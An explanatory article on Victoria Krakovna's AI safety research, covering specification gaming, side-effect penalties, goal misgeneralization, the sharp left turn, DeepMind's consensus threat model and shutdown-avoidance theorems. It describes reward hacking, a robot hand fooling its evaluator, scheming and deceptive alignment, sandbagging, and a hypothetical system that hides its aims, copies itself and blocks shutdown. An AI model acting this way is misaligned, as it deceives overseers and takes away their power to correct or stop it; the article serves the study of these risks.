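# Victoria Krakovna on AI threat models: research and changes of view, from the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind

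## From the Future of Life Institute to safety research at DeepMind

Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist in AI safety at Google DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) from advanced technologies. She studies how trained AI systems come to do things their designers did not intend, and how such failures could end in catastrophe. In AI safety, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular kind of AI failure would lead to serious harm.

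Krakovna took a doctorate in statistics and machine learning at Harvard, with a thesis on building interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow. In *Victoria Krakovna*, a question-and-answer profile from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Krakovna recalls joining the rationality community (a loose network of people interested in how to reason well) during graduate school and becoming convinced of the importance of the long-term future and of AI safety. That led Krakovna to co-found FLI, which later drew wide attention with a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Organizing FLI events put Krakovna in touch with AI researchers and shifted the thesis toward machine learning. Krakovna joined DeepMind's safety team after the doctorate and was there by November 2017, when *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), with Krakovna as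 third author, introduced a set of small test worlds for safety problems.

In the same profile, Krakovna speaks frankly about working on general AI before it exists: "many of my current assumptions are likely to be wrong."

### Specification gaming

In reinforcement learning, designers train a system, called the agent, by giving it numerical rewards, and the agent learns whatever behavior collects the most reward. In one well-known case, the agent steered a boat in the video game Coast Runners, and the designers wanted it to finish the race as fast as possible. To help it learn, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned that it could collect more reward by going in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over, so it stopped racing.

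The boat's behavior is an example of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective while defeating its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attributed it to the extra reward for hitting green blocks. Such bonuses are safe if they are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that the bonus equals the change in a score attached to each position, so returning to the same position gives no net bonus. The green-block reward was not potential-based, because the boat collected it again on every lap.

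Cases like this one used to be in several separate lists, by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and others. Krakovna merged them into a single public spreadsheet and added a form for anyone to submit more. By April 2020 it held around 60 examples. Krakovna later credited the original compilers and the submitters with the hard part of finding and summarizing the cases, and thought the list had a surprising amount of impact for so little work. Tufts University's announcement of the talk *Paradigms of AI alignment* describes Krakovna as often best known for the list.

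Krakovna and colleagues also argued in the 2020 post that the problem would get worse as learning algorithms improved. They attributed it to the task specification rather than the algorithm, and a better algorithm can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Learning the reward from human judgments does not remove the difficulty either. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping the ball. Their prediction has held up well. Since late 2024 researchers have publicized many cases of powerful reasoning models exploiting their objectives, and training these models to reason by reinforcement learning makes them do so substantially more often.

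### Side effects and relative reachability

Designers can also go wrong by leaving things out. If an agent is rewarded only for crossing a room, the reward implies that nobody cares about a vase standing in the way. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective, and described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". Writing down everything people value is hard, but a general rule of low impact might be easier to specify, and an agent that obeyed it would at least avoid the worst outcomes.

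Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the rule into a formula. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline, the state to compare it with (for now, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing). The number d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how heavily that deviation counts. The team's proposal for d was relative reachability:

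d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In a world without chance events, it equals γ to the power N, where N is the smallest number of steps from s to x and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, reachability is 1 when the agent can get to x and 0 when it cannot. The "max" means that only losses count, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with the baseline.

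Suppose an agent is in a room with one vase. The agent can be on the left or the right, and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. The agent starts on the left with the vase intact and would stay there if it did nothing, so that state is the baseline. With γ set to 1, the agent can reach all four states from the baseline. If it walks around the vase to the right-hand side, it can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0. If it walks through the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the detour reduces the task reward by 1 point, it is the better choice whenever β is above 2. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, which matters for tasks like making an omelette, where the reward should be able to outweigh the loss of the eggs.

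A second vase brings the number of states to eight. The penalty is now 4/8 = 0.5 for breaking one vase and 6/8 = 0.75 for breaking both. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the other. The relative reachability penalty also levels off, since each further broken vase adds half as much as the one before. Setting γ below 1 extends the penalty to damage that the agent could undo. At γ = 0.9, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.59, so breaking a vase that takes five steps to repair still incurs a penalty.

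The team tested this in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's path. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. With the older measure, the agent took the shortest route regardless of the baseline, because pushing the box either way made the baseline state unreachable. It took the longer route with relative reachability.

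### Why the baseline matters

The formula leaves s′ open, and much of Krakovna's work on side effects went into that choice.

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In the team's sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who will eat it. Eating the sushi eliminates options, so an agent using relative reachability with this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues called this interference. On a scale where 1 is the best behavior and 0 the undesired one, the penalized agent scored 0 and an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, which showed that the safety penalty had caused the interference.

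Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive, since the person eats the sushi in that world too, but it introduces a different one. In another version, the belt carried a vase that would break if it reached the end, and the agent earned a reward for lifting it off. The vase broke in the comparison world, so the agent kept receiving a small penalty for the difference after it had rescued the vase and collected the reward. It therefore put the vase back, a behavior called offsetting. The discounted penalty again scored 0, compared with 0.98 for no penalty.

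The 2018 paper favored a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed damage, the method also projects both states forward as if the agent did nothing further. Relative reachability with this baseline passed the sushi, vase and box tests.

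Two years later Krakovna gave up the stepwise baseline. Writing on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna described an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, an open door is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it, even though someone might walk in. Similarly, a driving agent receives the penalty for a pedestrian's predicted death when it first accelerates toward a red light. After that, running the light is the default, so braking counts as a deviation. In both cases the agent should offset its own earlier action, but the stepwise baseline discourages all offsetting, good or bad.

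Krakovna's remedy was to go back to comparing outcomes with the world in which the agent never acted, and to let the task reward prevent the bad kind of offsetting. If the agent earns reward for every moment the vase is intact, and not just once for the rescue, it has no incentive to put the vase back. This relies more on the reward function, which is where specification gaming comes from. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that an AI that finds a cure for cancer should not offset the longer lives that follow, and that nobody could list all such good consequences in a reward. Krakovna had no good answer, and added that for an agent that acts continuously, the world in which it never acted grows less and less like the real one and becomes a strange basis for comparison.

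By then Krakovna had also tried to derive the penalty from first principles, in a paper on future tasks. On this view, side effects matter because people may later want to do other things in the same environment, such as put flowers in the vase. In worlds without chance events, the derived penalty was equivalent to relative reachability, which Krakovna found reassuring. The derivation also provided a definition of interference, under which an agent avoids interfering if, when it has no task reward, its best option is to follow the baseline. The guarantee against interference did not extend to worlds with chance events.

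### Goal misgeneralization

All of these repairs aim at a better objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which Krakovna wrote with six others, showed that a correct objective may still not be enough. Its main example was an agent from an earlier project on learning by imitation. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed each episode, and it received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

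The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, moving deftly around obstacles while collecting negative reward, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, a failure of competence that led to much less negative reward.

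Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Shah and colleagues required only that the system be capable of the intended task and that its behavior look like a good solution to some other task. They did not assume that the system represents a goal internally or desires anything.

The boat and the sphere agent failed for different reasons. Circling was the best way to earn the boat's reward, so a better reward would have fixed the problem. The sphere agent's reward was correct, but in training "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" led to the same actions and so earned the same reward. The suggested fix is more varied training, for instance with unreliable partners, though designers are unlikely to foresee every variation that will matter. Krakovna and her co-authors also conceded that they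 had deliberately constructed many of their examples, so it is unclear how common the failure is in practice.

Misalignment is more dangerous in a more capable system. Misaligned power-seeking means gaining influence or resources, or avoiding shutdown, to pursue goals people did not intend. Scheming, also called deceptive alignment, means knowingly and covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. A scheming model could behave perfectly throughout training, so even a correct reward would not expose it. Krakovna, posting on Bluesky as vkrakovna (2025), called scheming a key safety concern as models advance. *Victoria Krakovna*, her mentor profile at the research training program MATS, lists tests of whether models tend to scheme as a particular focus.

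### "Paradigms of AI alignment" and the turn to threat models

In June 2022 Krakovna put these problems into one framework in "Paradigms of AI alignment: components and enablers", a post based on an overview talk. The post distinguishes what the designers wish for, the objective they write down, and the objective that the system's behavior reveals. The components of an aligned system are outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment, which the boat lacked, means that the written objective matches the wish. Inner alignment, which the sphere agent lacked, means that the behavior matches the written objective.

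Enablers are lines of research that make the components easier to get right. Krakovna included mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computations inside a neural network), the study of bad incentives, and foundational work on questions such as what makes a system an agent. Krakovna was fairly hopeful about interpretability because similar methods had worked on both image and language models despite their differences. Krakovna had worked on side effects for years but gave them only one paragraph, as a bad incentive alongside specification gaming. Krakovna listed power-seeking among the incentive problems that would remain even with a correct reward function.

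Krakovna's last post on impact measures under the name Vika is the baseline post of July 2020, and from August 2022 the posts are mainly about threat models. They include the DeepMind team's "consensus threat model", in which specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together lead to misaligned power-seeking. The open problems Krakovna described in a 2021 interview on AXRP may explain part of this change, although Krakovna was not announcing a departure. No baseline was satisfying, and nobody had run even the basic tests in realistic environments. Krakovna valued the research mainly for clarifying concepts, and thought it useful even if no one ever built an impact measure into an advanced system.

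Krakovna said the team worked on threat models because its research should target any catastrophe scenario it judged likely enough. When colleagues began to discuss one such scenario, they found that they had been interpreting it differently.

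## Two accounts of how misaligned AI could cause catastrophe

Krakovna's colleagues had been interpreting the sharp left turn differently. The term comes from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. It refers to a supposed rapid gain in general capability during which alignment methods that used to work stop working. Krakovna found the original account too vague to guide research. It also relied on an analogy with human evolution without explaining what would happen inside a machine learning system. Krakovna and three colleagues therefore restated it as separate claims in August 2022. A few months later, the team published its own threat model, which makes weaker assumptions.

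### Soares's argument

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that some team will eventually build an AI system whose abilities extend far beyond its training. The system would be skilled enough in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world more or less by itself. It would not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering.

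Soares expected the system's alignment to fail at the same moment, by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, and in practice those were apes that got hungry and enjoyed sex. When humans became able to reason about reproductive success, they did not adopt it as their goal, but went on enjoying good food and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

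Another, more direct reason Soares gave is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so training keeps pushing systems toward general competence. Nothing pushes them as strongly toward the goals people want, because a competent system can pursue almost any goal. Competence also works against safety training, since a system is more likely to achieve its goal if nobody shuts it down. Soares imagined a company that trains a system to accept shutdown in video games and concludes that alignment is easy, but the training fails once the system becomes generally capable.

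On this view, good behavior before the turn is little evidence of good behavior afterward. Soares admitted that this was an inconvenient property for a prediction. A better technical understanding of intelligence could undermine the prediction, and so might AI systems that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, although Soares could not specify those levels in advance.

### The restatement

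Krakovna (as Vika), Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, split the scenario into three claims:

- **Capabilities generalize far.** An AI system performs well in many domains that its training did not cover.
- **Alignment techniques fail.** Methods that worked on earlier systems stop working during the transition.
- **Humans cannot intervene.** Either the change is too fast for people to notice, or they notice and cannot fix the alignment in time.

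The scenario needs far-reaching generalization because nobody is going to train a system specifically to disempower humanity. Humans show that a mind with such general abilities is possible, but the scenario also assumes that AI developers are likely to find such a design and build it. It would be more dangerous if abilities in different domains all generalized at the same time, or if they did so in a sudden jump, but it doesn't require either.

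The team also proposed mechanisms, including one in which a system starts learning outside its training process. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its score. A system might improve faster than this by writing notes to itself and reading them later, much as human culture changes faster than human genes. Alignment methods that work by adjusting the network would not affect what the system learned from its notes. Building the system without a memory might not prevent this, because its outputs can enter the world and return as later inputs.

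The change could also be sudden if a system is gradually improving at many skills but lacks one that limits them all. Once it gains that skill, its other skills become more useful. The missing skill could be situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and how its training and deployment work. A model that gained it could apply its existing planning ability to its own circumstances. The team compared this to giving a language model a few worked examples in a prompt, which can bring out an ability it already had. No training happens at that point, so developers have no training step in which to correct the model.

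A model might also discover a faster way to think. The same computation that used to produce a day's worth of reasoning could then produce a week's worth, and safety measures designed for the slower model might no longer be enough.

### Keeping goals through the jump

In November 2022 Krakovna and co-authors published a second part, about the claim that alignment techniques fail. They thought the most promising plan was to align a model before the jump and rely on it to preserve its own goals during the jump. The plan might still succeed if people could no longer read the model's internal workings during the jump, because the model itself would do most of the work of preserving its goals.

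The model has to acquire good goals before it acquires situational awareness, because a model with bad goals that understands its training has a reason to hide those goals. Developers would start again if they found bad goals, early signs of deception, or situational awareness in a model that had no clear goals yet. They would also start again if they saw a jump coming and the model was not aligned. They would train a model to become situationally aware only if it had good goals.

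Such a model has a reason to keep its goals, because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the current ones. It might even avoid new ways of thinking that it expected to change them. But it has to be able to foresee the change, and if it can reflect on its goals only once it has every other general ability, that is too late to prevent the change. Krakovna and her co-authors thought some ability to reflect would probably come earlier. For example, many people can predict that going to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers without being especially good at planning.

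They were more cautious about another human example. Human values seem to have survived the development of language and writing, a large jump in capability. But people may not have preserved those values deliberately. Selection may have kept favoring an interest in relationships and social status.

The plan could fail before the jump because deceptive models may far outnumber aligned ones among the models that training can produce, and interpretability methods could not yet identify a system's complex goals. It could also fail during the jump if the model overlooked subtle changes in its goals or had only a rough idea of what people want.

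One reader objected that this missed the main danger, which was that a model could keep the same goals and still stop doing what people want, because those goals had matched human wishes only in familiar situations. Krakovna considered this problem part of preserving goals and agreed that it was a significant challenge. Krakovna expected a model that was sufficiently committed to helping people to ask for feedback when its understanding of the world changed. That answer depends mostly on finding such a model beforehand, and the authors were unsure that anyone would develop good enough techniques for this.

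### How good is the analogy with evolution?

In *Threat Model Literature Review*, a November 2022 survey of ten threat models, the DeepMind team criticized Soares's argument. The team thought Soares had identified a central problem, since an alignment technique has to keep working as systems become more capable. But it objected that he relied heavily on evolution and argued only briefly for the claim itself. Unlike evolution, AI developers can try to produce goals that hold up in new situations. The team also saw little evidence of sharp left turns in machine learning, where gradient descent tends to build up abilities slowly, but acknowledged that Soares would not expect such evidence in advance.

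Quintin Pope made a more detailed objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope argued that human abilities took off because humans began to pass on far more ideas than other animals do, and that language models have no comparable step ahead because they already absorb human knowledge in bulk. Pope accepted that AI could still advance quickly by doing AI research or refining its own training data. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Pope argued that researchers can already experiment with both processes, and expected alignment techniques to mostly carry over.

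Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agreed that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thought Pope had left out part of what explains human progress. People pass on ideas, but they also judge which ones make sense, discard the others and build on what remains. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help. Language models, by contrast, had improved because people kept giving them better training and more data. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the transition to AI that can develop knowledge in this open-ended way by itself, in any field. Byrnes suggested that the transition might take a couple of years.

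Mathematics suits this kind of learning because software can check whether a formal proof is correct. Byrnes's argument depends on AI learning to judge ideas in fields like military strategy and moral philosophy, which have no such checker.

Byrnes replaced evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. Ev gives them an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, checks that the design works in the Africa of that time, and leaves. In 2025 Ev returns to find ice cream, contraception and video games. People still have the same drives, but they have invented options that Ev never considered. Their knowledge kept up with these changes because false beliefs led to bad predictions, which people could notice and correct. Nothing similar corrected their goals when those stopped serving Ev's purpose.

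Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that evolution's result is not such a failure, since humans have not gone extinct and most people still want children. Byrnes answered that whether Ev would be pleased depends on what Ev wanted, which the story doesn't specify. Either way, Ev would be surprised, and the developers of a powerful AI system might not like how it surprises them.

Developers also have an advantage over Ev because they can supervise their creations. Pope and Beren Millidge have argued that alignment may generalize further than capabilities, since knowing what you want is usually easier than working out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly plague can still be against making one. An AI system that had learned such preferences could apply them to things its teachers could not do, and could ask when it was unsure. Byrnes thought this worked well as long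 as people took part at nearly every step, but was less reassured about systems that kept developing new ideas without people following along, and leaned toward pessimism about those.

A commenter replied that if each new model is only about 10 percent more capable than the one before, the methods that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes considered this irrelevant, because a system that learns by itself can change a great deal without anyone training a new model. Small steps between models help developers only if the models do not also change much between checks. This worry is narrower than the one Soares began with, and it does not depend on evolution or on a sudden jump.

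### The consensus threat model

The DeepMind team developed its own threat model from its literature review. The team sorted the ten threat models in that review by the technical fault that makes a system misaligned and by the path from that fault to catastrophe.

The technical faults are specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and a threat model can involve both. The team counted a fault as specification gaming whenever developers gave bad feedback on the training data. It defined good feedback strictly, as feedback that rewards exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. Under this definition, one bad reward among a huge number is enough for a fault to count as specification gaming, even if that reward made no difference, which the team acknowledged as a drawback.

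One path to catastrophe is misaligned power-seeking. Rohin Shah, a member of the team, illustrated this with a system that scores every plan by how many paperclips it would produce. Printing nonsense would produce none. Spending its designers' money on paperclips would produce a million, but then the designers would turn it off. The system could eventually produce vastly more if it behaved well while secretly looking for security flaws, copied itself to other computers and made itself impossible to shut down, so it chooses that plan. A real system could not compare every possible plan, and the review noted that it might be less likely to consider one this complicated.

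In the other path, many AI systems cause harm through their interactions, and people depend on them too heavily to stop them. The researcher Andrew Critch described a world in which companies automate management and then engineering, because any company that holds back loses to its competitors. Eventually the automated companies trade largely with each other, and even their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Which company automates first makes little difference, because competition pushes them all in the same direction.

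Five of the ten threat models combined specification gaming with goal misgeneralization and ended in misaligned power-seeking. The team put the sharp left turn under goal misgeneralization, though it was unsure whether specification gaming also contributed. It found no threat model in which goal misgeneralization led to catastrophe through interacting systems, and suggested developing one.

The team then asked what would be the most likely cause if misaligned AI did bring about an existential catastrophe. This is separate from how likely such a catastrophe is. Members differed on details, but the main steps were these:

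1. Developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) by scaling up existing deep learning methods, without many more fundamental innovations. They train a large general-purpose model and refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback.
2. Through a mix of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, training produces a system that compares plans by their outcomes and chooses the best one for a goal its designers did not intend.
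3. The system seeks power, because power gives it more ways to achieve that goal.
4. It hides its intentions, and developers fail to catch it, partly because its internal workings are hard to interpret.
5. Society responds inadequately to the warning signs, and people lose control.

Ajeya Cotra gave the closest existing account, which describes a model called Alex. Alex learns from human feedback to plan creatively, comes to understand its own training, and behaves well for as long as people remain in control.

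Some readers thought a catastrophe could happen without every step in the team's chain. Human feedback can reward deception even if no system plans to deceive anyone, as it did for the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If companies hand much of the economy to systems trained this way, people could lose control without any secret plot. One of the team's authors, speaking personally, guessed that a misalignment catastrophe with explicit deception was about 20 times as likely as one without it. The same author thought the added detail was useful for research, because if a system knows it is acting against its designers' wishes, researchers can try to extract that knowledge.

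The 20-to-1 figure was only a guess, and in 2022 there was little evidence for the middle of the chain. The review listed the limited evidence of power-seeking in machine learning systems as a weakness of a similar threat model by Paul Christiano. It also noted that even if deception would score well in training, training might be unlikely to find it.

### Krakovna's later reviews and DeepMind's 2025 approach

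Krakovna later reviewed both analyses on LessWrong and still endorsed them. Breaking the sharp left turn into claims had helped Krakovna understand it "better (or at all)" and Krakovna now saw it as a special case of the consensus threat model. In both, capabilities generalize far and people fail to intervene. But the consensus model does not require capabilities to generalize all at once or in a sudden jump, or alignment techniques to be fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems. It probably does require those techniques to fail in some way, for instance if interpretability tools miss a model's deceptive reasoning.

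Krakovna also considered how to classify "Deep Deceptiveness", a later threat model by Soares, which she summarized as the idea that avoiding deception is hard to separate from general capability. She thought it would probably be specification gaming if people cannot reliably tell deceptive reasoning from honest reasoning and so reward some of the deception. Giving feedback on the model's reasoning would not solve this problem. She thought it could also be goal misgeneralization if "non-deceptiveness" is too incoherent a concept for a model to extend to new situations.

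Deceptive alignment is the step in the chain where a system hides its intentions. Krakovna was unsure how likely this was to arise in large language models compared with other routes to catastrophe, and in particular whether such models would become goal-directed enough for it.

DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues) keeps much of the consensus model. Krakovna was one of its 23 core contributors. The paper still treats specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two sources of misalignment, and it proposes a response to each. To reduce specification gaming, developers improve their feedback by using AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. For instance, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. To limit goal misgeneralization, developers train the model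 on a wider range of situations. In case both measures fail, they also monitor the model and restrict its access, as they would with an employee they did not trust.

The plan leaves out the most extreme form of the sharp left turn. Shah and colleagues assumed that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as computing power, research effort and other inputs grow fairly gradually. If so, developers can test their methods on each generation of systems and correct mistakes. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI might speed up AI research. They thought they would very likely have missed some major problem if a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. They left to future work both changes in a system's goals over time and new risks from superintelligence. The plan therefore includes no direct successor to the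 2022 proposal for a model that preserves its goals through a jump in capabilities.

The 2025 paper also relies less on deceptive alignment than the consensus model did. Its definition of misalignment covers any case where an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and it uses "knowingly" very broadly. A model can meet this definition without hiding anything, for example if it has learned an instinctive bias or if training has convinced it that a harmful action is good.

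## Do AI systems pursue goals of their own? From argument to tests

The consensus threat model depends on a system that compares plans by their outcomes. Krakovna has named this kind of goal-directedness as one of her key uncertainties about AI risk. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects actions for their effect on an outcome instead of following learned habits. Goals and habits can produce the same behavior. The agent that followed its partner around the colored spheres may have had the goal of following it, or only the habit. Krakovna studied goal-directedness first with a theorem and later with tests of Gemini, Google's family of language models.

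### A theorem about shutdown

By 2022 Alex Turner and several co-authors had proved that most reward functions give an agent reason to keep its options open, which usually means staying switched on. "Most" here means most of all possible reward functions, but developers do not choose among those at random, since they train the agent toward something they want. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the result still holds for trained agents.

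They assumed that the agent learns a goal, and represented it as a list of rewards, one for each state of the world. This list may differ from the reward the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every list for which the trained agent's actions were the best available in the states it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit what the agent did, so both are in the set. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

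Suppose the agent is in a new situation, where one action shuts it down for good and the others keep it running. Krakovna and Kramar assumed that the agent cannot return from there to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the states ahead therefore made no difference to its behavior in training, and rearranging them gives a goal that is still in the set of goals consistent with that behavior.

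The proof uses rearrangements that swap just two rewards. An agent that shuts down collects the shutdown reward once, while an agent that keeps running can collect some rewards again and again. The value of returning to a state depends on its discounted visit count:

V = expected sum of γ^(t−1) over every step t at which the agent is in that state

The discount factor γ again sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. If shutdown is the best choice under some goal, it must have a higher reward than a state with V above 1, because otherwise the agent would do better by returning to that state. Swapping the two rewards gives the higher one to the state the agent can revisit, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.

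Say γ is 0.9 and the agent can either shut down or step into one of three rooms and stay there. If each room has a reward of 1, staying in one has a value of V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If shutdown has a reward of 20, shutting down is worth 20, so the agent shuts down. If one of the rooms has the 20 instead, staying there is worth 200, so the agent goes to that room. There are four places to put the 20, and the agent avoids shutdown in three of those cases.

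With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set. The share rises with γ because more distant states count toward n. A room that takes ten steps to reach has a V of about 3.9 at γ = 0.9, but 0.13 at γ = 0.7. If training picks a goal from the set at random, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

That "if" is one of several assumptions that the two researchers listed and hoped others would relax. They assumed that the world has a finite number of states and actions, that the discount factor is high, and that the new situation is cut off from everything in training. They also assumed that rewards are never negative, because shutdown might be the best outcome for an agent that lost points everywhere else. The result depends most on the other two assumptions, that training produces a goal at all and that it picks one at random.

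### Turner's objection

Turner, whose theorem the proof extends, thought those two assumptions were already known to describe real trained networks poorly. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that adjusts the network. Turner saw no good reason to expect the network to develop an internal reward function that it tries to maximize. Turner also regretted spending thousands of hours on the earlier power-seeking work.

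Turner's evidence came from a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. The training-compatible set includes goals that match the cheese reward in every training maze but reward only the bottom-left square in any other maze. Such arbitrary goals vastly outnumber sensible ones, so a goal chosen at random from the set would rarely send the mouse toward the cheese or the top-right corner. In new mazes, the trained network tended to head for the top right and, once there, to search more strongly for cheese. Turner had predicted roughly this by assuming that a network picks up motivations related to whatever accompanied reward in training.

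Another reader replied that an agent can act as if it were maximizing some reward without storing that reward anywhere. Turner agreed, but pointed out that some reward function nearly always fits behavior after the fact. The test is whether the assumption predicts the behavior beforehand, and in the maze it did badly.

Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the set was a strong assumption that might not hold, and that the set alone does not generally predict what a network will do in new situations. She still thought the set could predict a tendency to seek power, even where it could not predict anything else. The result assumed a standard reinforcement learning setup, and she did not intend it to apply to language models, though she thought some version might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner's mouse, which was motivated to reach corners and cheese, seemed to her to have something like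 training-compatible goals. She expected a system with such motivations to seek some power in new situations because power is useful in so many of them.

The two ended closer in their views than they began. Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from the assumptions but still disputed that the assumptions are likely to be true. The maze result is evidence against the assumption that an agent's goal is chosen at random. It is less relevant to Krakovna's informal argument, which requires only that the agent has some lasting motivation that staying switched on would serve. The theorem cannot establish whether language models have any such motivation.

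### Krakovna's grading of the evidence in 2023

Krakovna gave her own assessment later that year in *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. The group last updated its summary of the interview on October 12, 2023.

She graded the evidence for specification gaming as strong. By then there were more than 70 examples in AI systems, and others from human institutions. She was less sure about some of the language model examples, because it can be a matter of judgment whether a model is exploiting its objective or is not capable enough.

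The evidence for goal misgeneralization was weaker. In every example, a system that had behaved acceptably in training went wrong in a new setting, but none showed that the system had learned a goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Krakovna as saying, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." She thought researchers would need better tools for looking inside networks to diagnose the problem properly.

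Krakovna considered the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain. A possible example was sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user, which might build influence over that user. She thought it was probably a habit that training had reinforced. She did not think AI systems at the time were goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. She expected more capable systems to be at least somewhat more goal-directed, but did not know how much.

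Both of the weaker grades therefore reflect doubts about goal-directedness. Krakovna found the theoretical arguments about it inconclusive and had so far seen no convincing evidence of it in language models. It might be hard to achieve and might not arise naturally in these models, but a model that can imitate people can imitate people with goals. Asked what her view rested on, she guessed 60 percent concepts and 40 percent examples, adding that she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit."

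Rose Hadshar, who conducted the interview, talked to six researchers in all. None was a skeptic about existential risk, so their doubts are more telling than their agreement. Hadshar similarly concluded that the evidence for existential risk from misaligned power-seeking was concerning but inconclusive. Specification gaming had already done harm outside the laboratory. A healthcare system trained to predict medical costs rated Black patients as less sick than they were, because less money had been spent on their care. By contrast, every example of goal misgeneralization she found came from a demonstration. She suggested that harmful cases might be rare in practice because people are unlikely to deploy a system that works badly. For example, an image classifier that has learned to associate rulers with malignant tumors will be bad at finding tumors.

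Hadshar found no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Language models had given answers that expressed a wish for power and resources, but they might have been repeating the sort of thing people write. She still judged the theoretical argument that AI systems would seek power to be relatively strong, citing Krakovna and Kramar's proof among others. But these proofs assume a goal-directed agent, and in the same year one of their authors was unsure that language models would become such agents.

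In a later comment on the DeepMind team's earlier opinions, Krakovna described the best language models as "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability", meaning that they planned less toward outcomes than she might have expected. She still thought they were one of the safest routes to AGI for that reason.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Tests can avoid part of this argument. In 2025 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind worked on capability evaluations for scheming, which test whether a model is able to scheme. If it is not, it poses no risk of scheming whatever its goals are, so researchers do not have to settle what those goals are.

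This reasoning will stop holding as models improve. It also assumes that the model does its best on the test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. For the risk that people lose control of the model, Google now combines a capability assessment with an alignment assessment, which examines the model's tendency towards specification gaming, cheating and overreach.

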